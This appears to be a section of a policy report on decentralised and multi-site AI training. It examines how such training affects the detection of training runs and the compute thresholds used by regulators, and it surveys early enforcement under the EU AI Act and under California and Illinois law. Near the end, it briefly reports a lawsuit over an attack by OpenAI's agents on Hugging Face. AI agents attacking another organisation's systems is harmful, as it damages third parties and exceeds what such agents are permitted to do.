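Monitoring by site works best when each large model is trained at one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that single large data centres have suited regulators because they are easy to detect and few companies own them. It describes two newer arrangements, in which one company trains a model across several of its own sites or a community of participants trains one together over the internet.

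Ordinary pre-training is hard to spread out because chips have to coordinate constantly. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of a batch of text. Before starting the next batch, the groups must exchange their proposed changes to the model, average them and apply the same update. According to *Agora* (2026), this requires a very fast network, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one operator. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

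#### One company with several sites

A large company can divide a training run among distant sites by connecting them with dedicated fibre-optic cables. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested divided training with a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI also modelled a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on 23 sites across the eastern United States. The sites would exchange updates over 4,800 km of cable, which would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days and add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. No one has trained a model on that scale, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power.

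Such a run would show up in a register of clusters. The smallest site in the model has 300 megawatts, about 3% of the total, and runs at roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second, about six times the reporting threshold in the revoked American order. The regulator would only have to add up the sites with the same owner, and the cables between them would be further evidence that they work together.

#### Many participants over the internet

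Participants without dedicated cables have to exchange updates less often. In the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, sometimes hundreds, and then sends only the accumulated change. The sites average their changes and continue from the result. Each exchange amounts to merging models that share a starting checkpoint, so the unique sum gives the total compute.

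The largest public run of this kind up to early 2026 was probably Covenant-72B, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable chips could join, and participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold. By the shortcut formula, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold.

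Its scores are close to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2, but 80.6 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against 84.3 for Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so better training data since then could hide a loss of efficiency.

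Other results suggest that dividing training across sites weakens the model. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of about 6 for 10,000 sites. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), a small model trained on three supercomputers reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same training in one place. Communication took only 6% of the time, so the main drawback was a weaker model.

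Google DeepMind is also working on the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a version for training across distant data centres. According to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, the company used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The method needed 0.84 gigabits per second between eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional training.

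Those numbers matter for another proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is to keep chips in small groups and limit the connections between them so that the groups could not train one model together. A limit designed for conventional training would have to be more than 200 times lower to have the same effect on this method.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because each site can generate rollouts without communicating with the others. In INTELLECT-2, a run described by Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes helped generate rollouts, which took four times as much compute as updating the parameters. Regulators who identify training by its fast networks would miss rollout generation.

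#### Whether this undermines thresholds

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter post written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that multi-site training could make compute thresholds unworkable. Its main example is the customer check for cloud companies. If the check applies only above a fixed amount of compute per facility, a developer that spreads its training over several facilities may never trigger it. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, notes a similar weakness in the revoked order, which required reports only on clusters in a single data centre. SB 1047 used the same speed threshold but did not require the cluster to be in a single data centre.

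Both objections are about how regulators find a run. Neither affects the threshold for the model, because the location of the chips doesn't change the total compute. Pooling records by customer and owner would fix much of the weakness in the customer check.

It is harder to predict how soon networks of small participants could pass a threshold. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* stresses that distant chips are hard to synchronize. Epoch AI thinks the engineering is feasible, but that participants are unlikely to gather enough chips to match the leading developers this decade. In late 2025, the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models.

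That answer is more reassuring for a treaty about the most advanced models than for the EU, whose threshold is far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that a network as fast as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU threshold. Compute used for training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10^25 FLOP about a year after it and 10^26 FLOP in under two years.

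So far, decentralised training projects have not been hard to find, since they recruit participants in public and publish their results. For these projects, deciding who must report matters more than detection. The Commission's approach to consortia would usually make the coordinator the provider. For Covenant-72B, that would be the company Covenant AI. Networks that have no coordinator, or whose participants try to keep them secret, would be harder cases. Epoch AI concedes that decentralised training limits what regulators can enforce through large data centres.

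### Enforcement so far

Erben and colleagues judge that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements. The main obstacles are that powers over cloud companies' data are unclear and most data centres are outside the EU. For now, they recommend the three checks that need no new framework or agreement: two estimates from each developer, a search for models that perform unusually well for their compute, and protected channels for whistleblowers.

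The Commission can already act on the results. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a start-up like Alder, with hardly any revenue, the maximum fine is less than it spent on pre-training, so losing access to the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

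The Office used these powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which include the compute total. Neither account mentions a direct question about that total.

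The Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 103 to 306 models pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, there would be about three to eight models per person. The Office will therefore have to rely mostly on what developers report and look closely at only a few models.

The United States has no federal reporting rule. A newer order from President Trump sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute figure, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. States have gone further, with Illinois adopting a law in July 2026 that sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires annual audits by outside firms. The audits apply only to large frontier developers, so a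 company that wrongly classifies itself as below the threshold will have no auditor to correct the mistake.

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says the law relies on companies to disclose their practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. According to the paper, California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, among other implementation choices.

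No case in Europe or the United States seems to have depended on a compute count yet. The most prominent lawsuit is California's against OpenAI, from November 2026, over an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, which suggests that records can be hard to get even with a subpoena.

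The first dispute over a count is more likely to involve a company that modifies someone else's model, or a developer that reports a total just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A company of OpenAI's size is unlikely to be involved, because its largest models are probably so far above the thresholds that no plausible way of counting would change their status.
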